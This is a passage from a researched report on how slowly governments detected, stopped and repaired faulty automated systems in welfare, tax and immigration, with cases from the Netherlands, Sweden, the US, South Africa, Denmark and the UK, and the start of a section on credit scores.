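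In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. It had at first dealt with a few hundred families, and later expected about 26,000. By 2024 nearly 70,000 people had applied, and the government had accepted more than half of them. Officials had to reconstruct cases one at a time because files were incomplete and parents had lost jobs, homes and sometimes custody of their children. This work was still going on in 2025, and the cost had long since passed €5 billion.

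### Two systems for choosing whom to investigate

SyRI (System Risk Indication), another Dutch system, combined records from tax offices, benefits agencies, municipalities and other public bodies to flag addresses where fraud seemed likely. It too drew warnings before its launch. In 2014 the Council of State, which also advises on draft legislation, said it was hard to think of any personal data that the proposed rules would not cover, but the government went ahead that year.

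Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued over SyRI in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life, chiefly because outsiders could not check how the risk model worked. The government did not appeal. Deciding to stop the system took about five and a half years, but shutting it down was almost immediate. Officials had used it in only a handful of projects, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, so there was little to dismantle.

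The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a similar risk score for more than a decade. From 2013 a machine-learning model scored parents who claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child, and investigators looked into those with high scores. In 2018 the Inspectorate for Social Insurance, which oversees the agency, questioned whether the model treated people equally, but the agency rejected the criticism. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed data that the inspectorate had obtained and found that the model wrongly flagged women, people of foreign background, people on low incomes and people without degrees more often than others.

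The agency stopped using the model in 2025, after the Swedish privacy regulator began investigating. The problem was detected after about five years, and the decision to stop came after about seven. The inspectorate could criticise the agency but not order it to stop.

### Care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Medicaid, the American public health scheme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home. In Arkansas, nurses used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care they needed. From January 2016, the nurses entered answers to a questionnaire, and an algorithm sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32.

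The people affected noticed at once, but nobody could tell them the reason. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana et al., 2024) describes one person who wrote to ask the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state, and testimony in court revealed that the software had mishandled some diagnoses, including cerebral palsy. In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of it.

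The state's human services department then tried to bring the same method back as an emergency rule, saying it would otherwise have no way to set hours for new applicants. The judge blocked that too. The state moved to a different assessment system at the start of 2019, about three years after the launch. This was closer to replacement than reversal, because the nurses did not get their old discretion back.

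Idaho took longer to stop its system. In 2011 it introduced a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some budgets fell sharply. When families asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in January 2012 and soon won an order that put cuts on hold. Its lawyers eventually saw the formula. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017), the union's Jay Stanley writes that the state had built it from old records so full of errors that most had to be thrown away.

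A federal court held in March 2016 that the formula was unconstitutional. The state agreed in a settlement to develop a new one and was still working on it in the early 2020s. The early order protected people in the meantime, so Idaho's record is better than it looks from the dates, but it also removed some of the pressure to finish the new formula.

### South Africa's relief grant

The South African government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the first pandemic lockdown. It paid 350 rand a month, then about US$20, to adults with no other support. Millions of people applied, too many for the social security agency to interview, so it took applications online and used software to check each applicant against tax, payroll and unemployment insurance records.

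Within weeks the agency acknowledged that out-of-date records had led it to turn down many people who qualified. It later added a monthly check of applicants' bank accounts. If an account had received more than a set amount, most recently 624 rand, the software treated the applicant as having enough to live on, even if the money was a loan or a relative's contribution to a funeral.

The research group Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants went to court in 2023. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's rules unconstitutional, including online-only applications, the reliance on bank and database checks, and the broad definition of income. The ruling came more than four and a half years after the first signs of trouble.

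The government sought leave to appeal against the court's order to stop the procedure, and under South African law this normally suspends an order until the appeal is over. In mid-2025 no appeal court had ruled, and the agency was still using software to vet applicants. There was no programme to remedy wrongful refusals.

### Why governments carried on

Ministers usually said that they were protecting public money. But according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, Robodebt cost A$971 million and saved only A$406 million of the A$4.7 billion the government had expected. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new cases of fraud. Michigan collected a lot of money, but much of it came from people who owed nothing.

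Governments also relied on the approval of other institutions. Australian ministers could cite the Ombudsman, and the Dutch tax authority could cite years of court victories. The Ombudsman's approval was worth little, given how officials had obtained it. The Dutch authority had a better defence, because the Council of State had agreed that the law required it to reclaim the whole allowance. But the council changed its mind in 2019 while interpreting the same statute, so the law had allowed a milder approach all along. The Dutch parliamentary committee therefore criticised parliament and the courts as well as the authority. After the royal commission, the Australian Government likewise accepted that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court did.

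The Swedish agency and the Dutch ministry behind SyRI also argued that their systems only suggested whom to look at, and that a person made the final decision. This distinguishes them from MiDAS, which could find someone guilty of fraud without any human involvement. But an investigation can itself delay a payment, and an official who cannot see the reason for a high score has little else to go on. Michigan's 44% error rate suggests that human involvement is not much of a safeguard on its own.

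Arkansas had perhaps the most respectable reason for using an algorithm. Its officials argued that nurses gave different hours of care to people with similar needs and that a formula would treat them alike, which may well have been true. The judge ruled on the lack of public notice and never decided whether nurses or the algorithm did better. The coding errors show that the state applied its formula badly, but not that human assessment was fairer.

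South Africa's government pointed out that millions of people qualified for the grant under the rules, and that paying all of them would have cost more than the Treasury had set aside. The High Court did not accept this as a reason to exclude people who were entitled to the money. The software's errors helped keep the grant affordable, so correcting them would mean finding more money or openly tightening the rules.

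### Which delay was longest?

Most of these durations are approximate, and several depend on which warning counts as the first.

| Procedure | Detection | Decision | Shutdown | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | 5 years | Days | 1 year for most refunds, 8 years 8 months for compensation |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Up to 18 months | 4 months | Short | 2 years for refunds, 8 years 5 months for the settlement |
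| Dutch childcare benefits | 4 years | 3 years | Short | Unfinished after 5 years |
| SyRI | None | 5½ years | Almost immediate | Little to repair |
| Swedish risk score | 5 years | 7 years | Short | Unclear |
| Arkansas care hours | Months | 2 years | Up to 7 months | Unclear |
| Idaho care budgets | Months | 4 years | Years, with cuts on hold | Mostly avoided by the early order |
| South African grant | Weeks | 4½ years | Waiting on the appeal | Not begun by mid-2025 |

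Repair was the longest delay in the three largest scandals, at least if it includes compensation as well as refunds. This delay matters enormously to the people waiting, but it cannot have kept the procedure going because it comes after the procedure has stopped. The prospect of paying refunds might have kept it going, as in the window model.

Decision time was the longest in most of the other cases. Michigan is the exception, perhaps because its agency could stop automated fraud findings and keep the rest of its new system.

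Shutdown was usually the shortest delay, which is evidence against blaming these failures on lock-in. Once Australia decided to stop relying on income averages, it did so within days. There is no evidence that stopping in January 2017 would have been any harder, and the refunds would have been much smaller. Not stopping then looks like a real failure in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms.

Robodebt, MiDAS, SyRI and the Swedish and Dutch risk models all looked for fraud or overpayment. An agency can suspend that kind of check, at least for a while, without interrupting anyone's benefits. The procedures in Arkansas, Idaho and South Africa decided who got care or money, so the agencies needed a fallback before they could safely switch them off. Arkansas took months to find one, and Idaho took years.

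## How do shared data and old code hold tax systems in place?

Australia could stop raising debts on averaged income within days partly because few other systems depended on those debts. By contrast, a tax authority needs its main records for refunds and reminders, and benefits offices and statisticians often need them too. These data dependencies build up gradually, usually for good reasons.

### One register, many users

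A home address in the Netherlands is a simple example. The dependency forms roughly like this:

1. A municipality records where someone lives in the civil registry.
2. To spare people from giving their address again and again, the law tells other public bodies to use the registry's version.
3. Each body builds its own rules on that field. A benefits office may treat two adults at one address as a household, while a parking office may give permits only to registered residents.
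4. These bodies stop collecting addresses themselves, and lose the forms and staff they once used to check them.
5. Some of their decisions become inputs to others, for example when a household on benefits gets a discount on local charges.

*The digital cage* (Peeters and Widlak, 2018) examines how this registry can exclude people from public services. *Dismantling Digital Cages* (Nouws, Janssen and Dobbe, 2022) explains the term. The sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy as an iron cage of rules and procedures. In a digital cage, shared data and algorithms impose many of the constraints, and these bind officials and other computer systems as well as citizens.

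In *The Digital Cage*, the summary of a talk to the Dutch computing association NLUUG, Widlak gives the example of Esther, who travels abroad so much for work that she loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. The Dutch registry treats people who spend at least eight months of a year abroad as having left the country, so every office that turns Esther away may be applying its own rules correctly.

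A simple mistake can spread in the same way. Nouws and colleagues retell Peeters and Widlak's case of a woman whose car was registered incorrectly. She ended up with large, erroneous tax debts at several public organisations. Nobody had told her about the registration, and she could not find out who had made the mistake or which organisation could correct it.

Shared data can therefore make errors slower to detect and to repair. An agency that checks its decision against the register will find that the two agree, because the decision came from the register. Correcting the register doesn't necessarily undo the decisions that other agencies have already based on it.

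We can't tell from these individual stories how often such errors happen. Sharing data also saves people a lot of form-filling, and a correction can spread as easily as a mistake if agencies design for it. Nouws and colleagues think agencies often don't. In a small study, they sat in on ten meetings of a group of Dutch public bodies in 2020, interviewed four of its project leaders, and found that designers concentrated on the technology and overlooked institutional remedies. An institutional remedy might be an office with the power to correct an error at every agency at once.

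Dependencies also make deliberate changes harder. Suppose 30 systems read a register, and each has a 95% chance of being ready for a new data format on the agreed day. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 30 are ready is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. The register's owner can avoid a single risky switch by sending out the data in both the old and new formats, but then the operators of the other systems have little reason to stop using the old one.

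### The Individual Master File

The best-documented case of this kind is at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. Its Individual Master File has held the tax accounts of individuals since the early 1960s. According to an IRS privacy assessment (2026), the agency's systems and staff generate transactions such as returns, payments and corrections during the day. Each night a series of batch programs checks these, posts them to the accounts and analyses the results. The file then sends out data for refunds, taxpayer notices and reports.

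Staff see only extracts from the Master File, through another old system, the Integrated Data Retrieval System, which more than 60,000 employees use every day. The assessment lists over 30 connections to the file, including the agency's fraud detection and notice systems, the Social Security Administration and the Census Bureau. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) that virtually all IRS systems depend on the file directly or indirectly.

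On 17 April 2018, the last day for filing returns, a fault in the hardware supporting the file brought down almost every other IRS service, including the one for paying tax online, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IRS Warned Congress of “Catastrophic System Failure” Six Months Before Tax Day Outage*. The agency gave everyone an extra day. The faulty hardware was only 18 months old, so the outage is better evidence of the danger of dependency than of age.

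### Almost sixty years of replacements

Old code can also make tax rules harder to change. Replacing the Master File would not be a reversal in the sense used so far, since nobody wants clerks to calculate 163 million people's taxes by hand, but the attempts to replace it give some idea of how long a tax authority may need to replace old code.

| Programme | Years | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
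| Automated Tax Administration System | 1968–1978 | US$1.8 billion proposed | Abandoned |
| Tax Systems Modernization | 1986–1997 | About US$4 billion spent | Scrapped |
| Customer Account Data Engine (CADE) | 1998–2009 | About US$400 million spent | Stopped with 15% of the planned capability |
| CADE 2 and related projects | Since 2009 | US$2 billion by September 2024 | Partly in use |

These amounts aren't directly comparable. Tax Systems Modernization covered far more than the Master File, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

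The first programme ended because its expected benefits were small for its cost and the IRS could not guarantee that it would meet federal privacy rules. The second grew out of a redesign that began in 1982. GAO reported in 1995 that the IRS had spent US$2.5 billion on it and expected to spend more than US$8 billion by 2001. Two years later, a senior IRS official admitted that the new systems did not work in the real world.

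CADE was due in 2001 but went live in 2004, and GAO expected its first versions to process less than 1% of the returns filed in 2005. The project also exceeded its first cost estimate, whether that was US$66 million, as the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* (2024) reports, or US$254 million, as IEEE Spectrum reports.

CADE 2 was even slower. GAO's *Cost and Schedule Performance of Selected IRS Investments* (2021) found that the IRS had changed the programme's goals seven times between 2016 and 2019 alone. One major milestone had slipped from 2014 to 2023, and the IRS now expected CADE 2 to replace only the file's core functions. In 2021 the agency planned to retire the whole file by 2030, and it later moved the date up to 2028.

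### Money, management or code?

Observers disagree about why these programmes keep failing. After the 2018 outage, John Koskinen, a former IRS commissioner, blamed years of budget cuts. Robert Charette, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, replied that the agency had already spent billions with little result. Congress approved nearly US$6 billion for the current modernisation programme between 1998 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and set aside another US$4.8 billion in 2022. Money was not the main constraint in the 2024 financial year, at least. The IRS planned to spend US$338 million on modernising the Master File that year but spent only US$267 million, partly because of changes to contracts.

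Management seems to explain more. Tax Notes' *The Modernization Program That Would Not Die* (2025) reports that a national commission blamed the failure of the 1990s programme on the lack of a consistent long-term strategy. Changes of leadership at the IRS and the Treasury had repeatedly altered the redesign plan.

Some interruptions were sensible. By September 2022 the IRS had suspended six modernisation projects, two of them essential to retiring the Master File. This let it move US$400 million to clearing the pandemic backlog of paper returns and letters. Taxpayers were waiting for refunds, and the old file still worked. But something is nearly always more urgent than replacing a system that still works. This is much the same problem that Pierson describes in politicians with short horizons.

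The tax calendar also leaves little time to switch systems. In 2024 the IRS postponed its move to a new processing engine until after the 2025 filing season, a delay that a watchdog estimated could cost up to $70 million (Government Executive, *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million*, 2024). A failure in the middle of filing season could easily have cost more.

Sam Corcos, a Treasury adviser from the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, said in March 2025 that a private company, such as a midsize bank, would typically make such a move in a few years for perhaps a few hundred million dollars. He also said the programme was US$15 billion over budget, but Tax Notes could not get the IRS to confirm this. A midsize bank has fewer customers than the IRS, and Congress doesn't redesign its products every year. Still, size and complexity alone can't easily explain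 fifty-odd years of attempts.

### The file in 2026

In March 2025 the IRS paused all 23 of its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities, and by June it had drafted nine replacement initiatives, but work on the Master File continued. According to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, the new engine has been handling some of the file's critical runs since mid-2025. Programmers have converted several of the runs that prepare transactions for posting from very low-level assembly language into Java, with some help from AI tools. They plan to convert more in 2026 and 2027, and are only now starting on the runs that finalise accounts.

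In the 2025 financial year, the IRS spent US$292 million on managing tax accounts, a category that includes this work and some business tax systems. It expects to spend US$316 million in 2026 and US$271 million in 2027. In May 2026 the agency still described the Master File as a core system. The pause makes the old target of 2028 doubtful.

This isn't clearly a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. The file processes returns every year, and its programmers add each year's changes in tax law. A replacement that cost billions and then broke down in April would have been worse. The stronger reason to replace it is that fewer and fewer people understand the old code. The IRS says that new recruits don't know the old languages, and that most of those who do are old enough to retire. The agency also cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first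 IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*).

The IRS plans to rewrite the software of its Integrated Data Retrieval System but keep screens that look and work very much like the old ones, so that it doesn't have to retrain its staff. The typewriter makers David describes made a similar choice when they kept the keyboard layout that typists already knew. The IRS's decades-old working habits could therefore outlast the code that created them.

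### How common is this?

The Master File is an extreme case, but other federal systems are also old. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 large federal agencies for the legacy systems they most needed to modernise and received 69. It scored these on age, cost, security and other measures, and picked out the 11 in the worst state. Those 11 were 23 to 60 years old, with an average age of about 41. Eight used outdated programming languages, seven had known security weaknesses and four ran on unsupported hardware or software. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons.

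GAO made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising only three of them. Of the 11 systems on the new list, two had no plan and only three had a complete one, with milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what to do with the old system.

The federal government spends more than US$100 billion a year on IT, and agencies typically report that about 80% of this goes on running and maintaining existing systems. That share includes upkeep of new systems, though people often quote it as the cost of old technology. An organisation that had just modernised everything would also spend most of its IT budget on upkeep. This spending leaves a fairly small share for replacements, and an agency running an old and a new system side by side has to pay for both.

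### A tax the court rejected

Software that is slow to change can become a legal problem when a court orders a tax authority to use different rules. The Dutch income tax sorts income into three "boxes", and Box 3 covers savings and investments. The law taxed an assumed return on this wealth rather than what people had actually earned. From 2017 it also assumed that richer people kept a larger share of their wealth in investments, even if they didn't.

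In 2021, a single person with €250,000 paid tax on €200,000 of it. The law assumed a return of about 1.9% on the first €50,000 and 4.5% on the remaining €150,000, or roughly €7,700 in total. The tax rate was 31%, so the bill was nearly €2,400, even if all the money was in a savings account and had earned next to nothing that year.

On 24 December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that this method violated the right to property and the ban on discrimination when people had earned less than the law assumed. The new coalition government had already planned to tax actual returns from 2025. It then moved the date to 2026, then to 2027, and finally to 1 January 2028, six years after the ruling.

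The tax authority responded quickly where it already had the data. Banks reported people's balances every year, so during 2022 it could begin recalculating tax using each person's real mix of savings and investments, with an assumed return for each type of asset. Taxing actual returns takes much more information, such as rents, dividends, costs and changes in value over the year. Banks and brokers have to change what they report, and the authority has to build a system to receive the new data. The authority said its income-tax systems, which it was already modernising, couldn't absorb so large a change any sooner.

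That was only part of the delay. The government did not send parliament a bill until May 2025, almost three and a half years after the ruling. In that time, ministers argued over whether to tax gains that people had not yet cashed in, a cabinet fell, and the Council of State criticised the plan as too complicated. The lower house passed the bill in February 2026, which left nearly two years for building and testing. The authority had said it needed a vote by mid-March to be ready for 2028.

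The software alone probably accounts for about two of the six years, and politics for most of the rest. The two causes overlap, because some of the political argument was about what the tax authority could administer. But even a new system couldn't have applied rules that parliament had not yet written. The government estimated that each further year of delay would cost it more than €2 billion in revenue, so it had little reason to exaggerate the technical difficulty.

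The courts also found that the authority could do more than it had offered. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the interim method was still unlawful for people whose actual return was lower than the assumed one. About a year later, the authority introduced a form for reporting actual returns, so it was able to tax them well before 2028, at least for people willing to do the paperwork. This is expensive for the state because only people who stand to gain will fill in the form.

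### Denmark turns it off

Denmark took the opposite risk. In 2005 it moved the collection of unpaid public debts from the municipalities to the national tax agency, then called SKAT. The debts included taxes, fines and student loans, and were owed to hundreds of public bodies. SKAT planned to collect them all through one automated system, EFI, which finally went live in September 2013.

EFI had to apply the right rules to each kind of debt, using data that these bodies had recorded in different ways, and it often failed. The government's lawyers found that the system was collecting debts unlawfully, including some that were too old to enforce. In September 2015, two years after the launch, the tax minister shut down automated collection.

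The decision and the shutdown were both quick, and legally there may have been no other choice. But SKAT had almost no fallback, because it had already shed many of its debt collectors, expecting EFI to do their work. The replacement system took on creditors in stages, the last of them by around the end of 2020, five years after the shutdown. Staff still had to clean up the data on many older debts before they could safely collect them.

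Meanwhile, the debt awaiting collection grew from roughly 80 billion kroner in 2015 to more than 140 billion (about US$20 billion) in the early 2020s. The shutdown did not cause all of the increase, because interest kept accumulating and many debtors could never have paid. Parliament passed a law to stop debts from expiring while the state had no reliable way to collect them, and later extended it. People whose debts would otherwise have lapsed remained liable because the government's software had failed.

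Denmark's property valuations took even longer to repair. In 2013 the national audit office found that the tax agency had valued most homes inaccurately, and the government suspended new valuations. It began building a better statistical model, but only a small group of homeowners had received new valuations by the end of 2021. Most owners received a provisional figure in September 2023, ten years after the suspension, and some were so obviously wrong that they caused another scandal. New property tax rules took effect in January 2024.

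In the meantime, the authorities continued to use 2011 valuations as a fallback for about 1.7 million homes. This kept the tax coming in, so ministers could tolerate the delay more easily than owners could. Owners whose homes had been overvalued in 2011 could go on overpaying for a decade, and the government eventually had to promise refunds.

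## What happened when immigration algorithms were challenged?

Danish homeowners could at least read their own valuations and vote against the politicians responsible. People who apply for a visa usually live abroad, can't vote in the country that turns them down, and may never learn that software rated their application. Faults in immigration procedures might therefore take longer to discover.

### The visa streaming tool

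In 2015 the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, began using software to sort visa applications. Clerks entered an applicant's details, and the "streaming tool" worked through yes/no questions and rated the application green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). An official then made the decision. The immigration minister, Caroline Nokes, described the tool as an automated flowchart that only allocated applications and did not decide them, according to Parallel Parliament (2019), a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

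The colour affected how much attention an application got. Bolt (2017) reports in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* that the Croydon office expected an official to decide 75 green visit applications a day, but only 25 red ones. In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, that is 6 minutes for each green application and 18 for each red one. Managers concentrated on checking decisions that went against the colour, so officials created less work when they agreed with it.

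In January and February 2017, Croydon refused 3.64% of visit applications rated green, 18.92% of those rated amber and 51.41% of those rated red. An accurate tool would also produce a gap like this, so the figures alone don't show that the ratings influenced officials.

The Home Office relied on an exception in equality law to use nationality in the ratings. Race discrimination, including discrimination by nationality, is normally unlawful in Britain, but a minister may authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and the tool automatically rated their applications red. Nationality could also count against other applicants in combination with other facts. A country could get onto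 the list through a high number of "adverse events" involving its citizens, which included overstaying and illegal working but also visa refusals.

### How refusals could lead to more refusals

Counting refusals creates a possible feedback loop, which is easiest to see with numbers. All the figures in this example are invented.

Countries A and B each have 1,000 applicants a year, and the two groups are equally honest. The ministry lists any country whose refusal rate was above 12% the year before. Officials refuse 4% of green applications. They examine red ones longer and more suspiciously, and refuse 20% of them, even though the applicants are similar. One year a gang sells forged bank statements in country A, which raises the country's refusal rate to 15%. The police then shut the gang down.

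| Year | A's rating | A's refusals | B's rating | B's refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the forgeries | Green | 150 | Green | 40 |
| One year later | Red | 200 | Green | 40 |
| Two years later | Red | 200 | Green | 40 |

Country A now stays on the list indefinitely. It has 160 more refusals a year than B, although its applicants are no different. If officials refused only 10% of ordinary red applications, A would drop off the list after a year. Once listed, a country stays listed if the threshold is above the refusal rate its ordinary applicants would face if rated green, but below the rate they would face if rated red.

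The ministry could break the loop by counting only events that its own officials don't cause, such as overstaying. But this evidence would also be incomplete, because people wrongly refused a visa never get the chance to visit and go home on time.

The real list also counted other adverse events, which would have weakened the loop. The Home Office did not reveal how the tool weighted its factors, so outsiders could not work out how strong the effect was. The blog compares the tool to reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts itself by trial and error. That doesn't fit Nokes's account of a flowchart, but the loop could arise even without software that learns, as long as someone updated the list using the previous year's refusals.

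### From warning to withdrawal

The first documented warning came in a July 2017 report by Bolt, then Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, about two and a half years after Croydon adopted the tool. He saw a risk that it would become "a de facto decision-making tool", because officials might look for evidence that fitted the tool's colour rating and discount the rest. The Home Office strongly rebutted this, as he recalls in *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020).

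Both sides later misdescribed the warning. Campaigners cited it as a finding that the tool had already become a decision-maker. Nokes told MPs that the report contained no concerns about streaming leading to refusals, and that over 51% of applications marked for further scrutiny had succeeded. She seems to have presented a refusal rate as a success rate, since Croydon refused 51.41% of red visit applications.

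The Financial Times brought the Home Office's visa tool to wider attention on 9 June 2019. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a campaign group of technology lawyers, then tried to find out how it worked. They learned that it used nationality only after a lengthy process, according to the Digital Freedom Fund (2020), which helped pay for their case. *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that the two groups asked the High Court in June 2020 to suspend the tool and declare it unlawful.

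Government lawyers wrote back on 3 August, before any hearing. They denied that the tool was discriminatory but said the Home Office would stop using it while it redesigned the process. Three days later the Home Office told staff to stop using it immediately. The decision came three years after Bolt's warning but only about two months after the lawsuit began.

The pandemic probably made the tool easier to withdraw. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, reports that senior managers saw it as a good time to do so because so few people were travelling. In a normal year the UK received about 2.5 million visit applications, and sorting them by hand would have been much harder. The Home Office had also closed 101 of its overseas decision centres between 2008 and 2018, so it could not easily have sent the work back to officials abroad.

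The case ended without a ruling, so no court ordered the Home Office to reopen past refusals.

### The list comes back

Under the new process, clerks checked four things by hand:

- whether the applicant had recently travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in one of a group of mostly EU countries
- whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- whether the applicant or their sponsor had been in work for the past two years
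- whether the visit would last less than a month

An application that met at least three of these conditions went to a junior official, and the rest went to a more senior one, regardless of nationality. The Home Office had adopted different rules, so it had reversed the procedure and not just replaced it.

On 30 October 2021, just under fifteen months after it had stopped using one, the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. In November it introduced a database that automated part of the sorting of applications. Neal's inspectors found 41 risk profiles, covering 21 nationalities, that sent applications to senior officials. These profiles combined nationality with other facts. The Home Office gave the example of a first-time traveller from a listed country who claims to work for a particular employer, after other applicants naming that employer had submitted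 forged bank statements.

Asylum claims and refusals still affect the list, but the only refusals that now count are those made under the rules on deception and false documents. This should weaken the loop, though an official who expects deception may still be quicker to find it.

The inspectors thought the new system was, on balance, lawful and that officials generally decided applications on their merits. They also heard that extra checks in Croydon had uncovered 80 to 100 forgeries in one week, so the Home Office had some reason to want targeted scrutiny back. But the Home Office was behind on its own monitoring, with thirteen profiles past their review dates by up to 65 weeks. In August 2020 it had promised to finish the redesign by the end of October that year, but in early 2023 it still called the process "interim".

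### Removing the option to release

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took advantage of how easy software is to change and made one of its procedures harsher. ICE arrests people it may deport and decides whether to detain them in the meantime. Since 2012, officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment, which is supposed to weigh the danger a person poses and the chance that they will abscond. According to The Intercept (2020), the program originally had four possible outputs: detention without bond, detention with possible release on bond, outright release, and referral to a supervisor.

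ICE removed the bond option from its risk assessment tool in 2015 and the release option on 5 June 2017. After the second change, an officer who wanted to release someone had to override the tool's recommendation to detain. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said this change brought the program into line with an executive order from President Trump, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

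*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compares decisions before and after the change. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Because the change was sudden, this sharp drop was probably due to the software and not to a different mix of people. Officers still released some people against the software's advice, but about 5,000 more people stayed in detention for every 100,000 decisions.

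ICE could change the program with almost no effort. A detained person could hope for an override or ask an immigration judge for bond, but could not restore the option ICE had removed. ICE could presumably have restored it as quickly as it had removed it, so the change stayed in place because the agency wanted the new result, not because of lock-in.

Outsiders also took years to find out how the program worked. In 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had removed the release option, and the New York Civil Liberties Union requested ICE's records that July and later went to court. Evans and Koulish (2020) were the first to publish the program's method, in *Manipulating Risk*, eight years after ICE began using it. They argue that political preferences shaped its recommendations more than risk did.

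### A pause of up to six hours

The EU's Entry/Exit System records the fingerprints and faces of most short-term visitors from outside the EU and works out whether they have overstayed. The EU let border authorities stop collecting this biometric data for up to six hours at a time, but only during a 150-day period that ended on 6 September 2026 (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*).

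The pause was meant to relieve queues. Checking a passenger now took 90 seconds instead of 20, according to *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026). If 200 passengers get off a plane and share four desks, the last one waits about 17 minutes at the old speed and 75 minutes at the new one.

By early July some queues had reached five hours, and airports were asking for suspensions (Lilley, *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours*, 2026). The EU acknowledged problems at 20 "difficult spots" but refused to suspend the whole system (Corry, *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints*, 2026). In late August it also declined to renew the six-hour pauses, although nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for more time.

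On the first day after the legal power to pause the system expired, passengers at Prague waited two and a half hours, though early reports put the average wait at only 13 minutes. Just over a week later, Corry (2026) reported in *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* that nine countries could delay full enforcement after all, with no fixed new deadline. Governments had still found some room to negotiate.

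A pause like this helps when a system is too slow, and it gives border guards a reason to stay able to work without the system. It does little for someone the system has wrongly recorded as overstaying, because the record will still exist six hours later.

### Why faults take so long to find

Passengers in a five-hour queue know immediately that something is wrong, and airlines have a financial reason to complain on their behalf. A refused visa applicant, however, sees only their own refusal. Detecting a pattern requires comparing applicants from many countries, and only the Home Office had all the data.

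Weak appeal rights make automated procedures harder to reverse. Chi Onwurah, an MP who questioned Nokes about the tool, pointed out that people refused a visit visa could not appeal or get their fee back. Robodebt's victims could go to a tribunal, which had made about 29 written decisions against income averaging by May 2017. Refused visitors had no similar way to build up a record.

Some applicants had British contacts who could speak up for them. When officials refused visas to several Nigerian graduates coming to an alumni meeting in Newcastle, Onwurah intervened and the Home Office approved the visas, but nobody learned from this how it was sorting applications.

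*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused, cancelled or banned, mostly in Europe and North America. Only three were in immigration, with one more in border control. The list relies on public information, so it would miss any system that an agency dropped quietly, which may be one reason it includes so few immigration systems.

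Secrecy can add years to a challenge. The Home Office uses another tool to choose which couples to investigate for sham marriages. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for information about it in November 2020. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* reports that the charity learned of eight criteria but could read only two, the couple's age difference and whether they had travelled together. In February 2024 a judge dismissed the charity's challenge to the refusal to disclose the rest, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024). The judge had seen the criteria in a closed part of the hearing.

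The Home Office argues that publishing such criteria would help people evade them. This is a good argument in some cases, since forgers who learned that officials were checking one employer's staff would name a different employer. The argument is weaker for nationality, which most applicants can't change. It hardly applies to ICE's missing release option, since knowing about it wouldn't have helped anyone get out of detention. Bolt suggested in 2020 that parts of the streaming tool might be sensitive for political rather than immigration reasons, and he urged the Home Office to be as open as it could.

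An agency can also keep its criteria from the public while showing them to an independent inspector. Bolt's inspectors had access to Home Office staff and data, and they identified the danger two years before the newspapers did. But Bolt could only make recommendations, which the Home Office was free to reject. The campaigners knew much less about the tool, but they could take the Home Office to court.

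## Why is an established credit score so hard to replace?

People refused a loan, like people refused a visa, may never learn how software rated them. The software that rates borrowers usually belongs to a private company, but credit scores still matter to official decisions because public bodies and laws rely on them. In the United States, a government regulator approves the scores that lenders may use for a large class of mortgages. In the European Union, the law treats some scores as decisions in themselves.

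The two cases below were attempts to replace a credit score, and nobody in them proposed going back to loan officers who judged applicants personally. They give some idea of how long it takes to change a score that thousands of organisations use.

### How a score works

A credit score predicts how likely someone is to repay. The company that calculates it groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as those others have.

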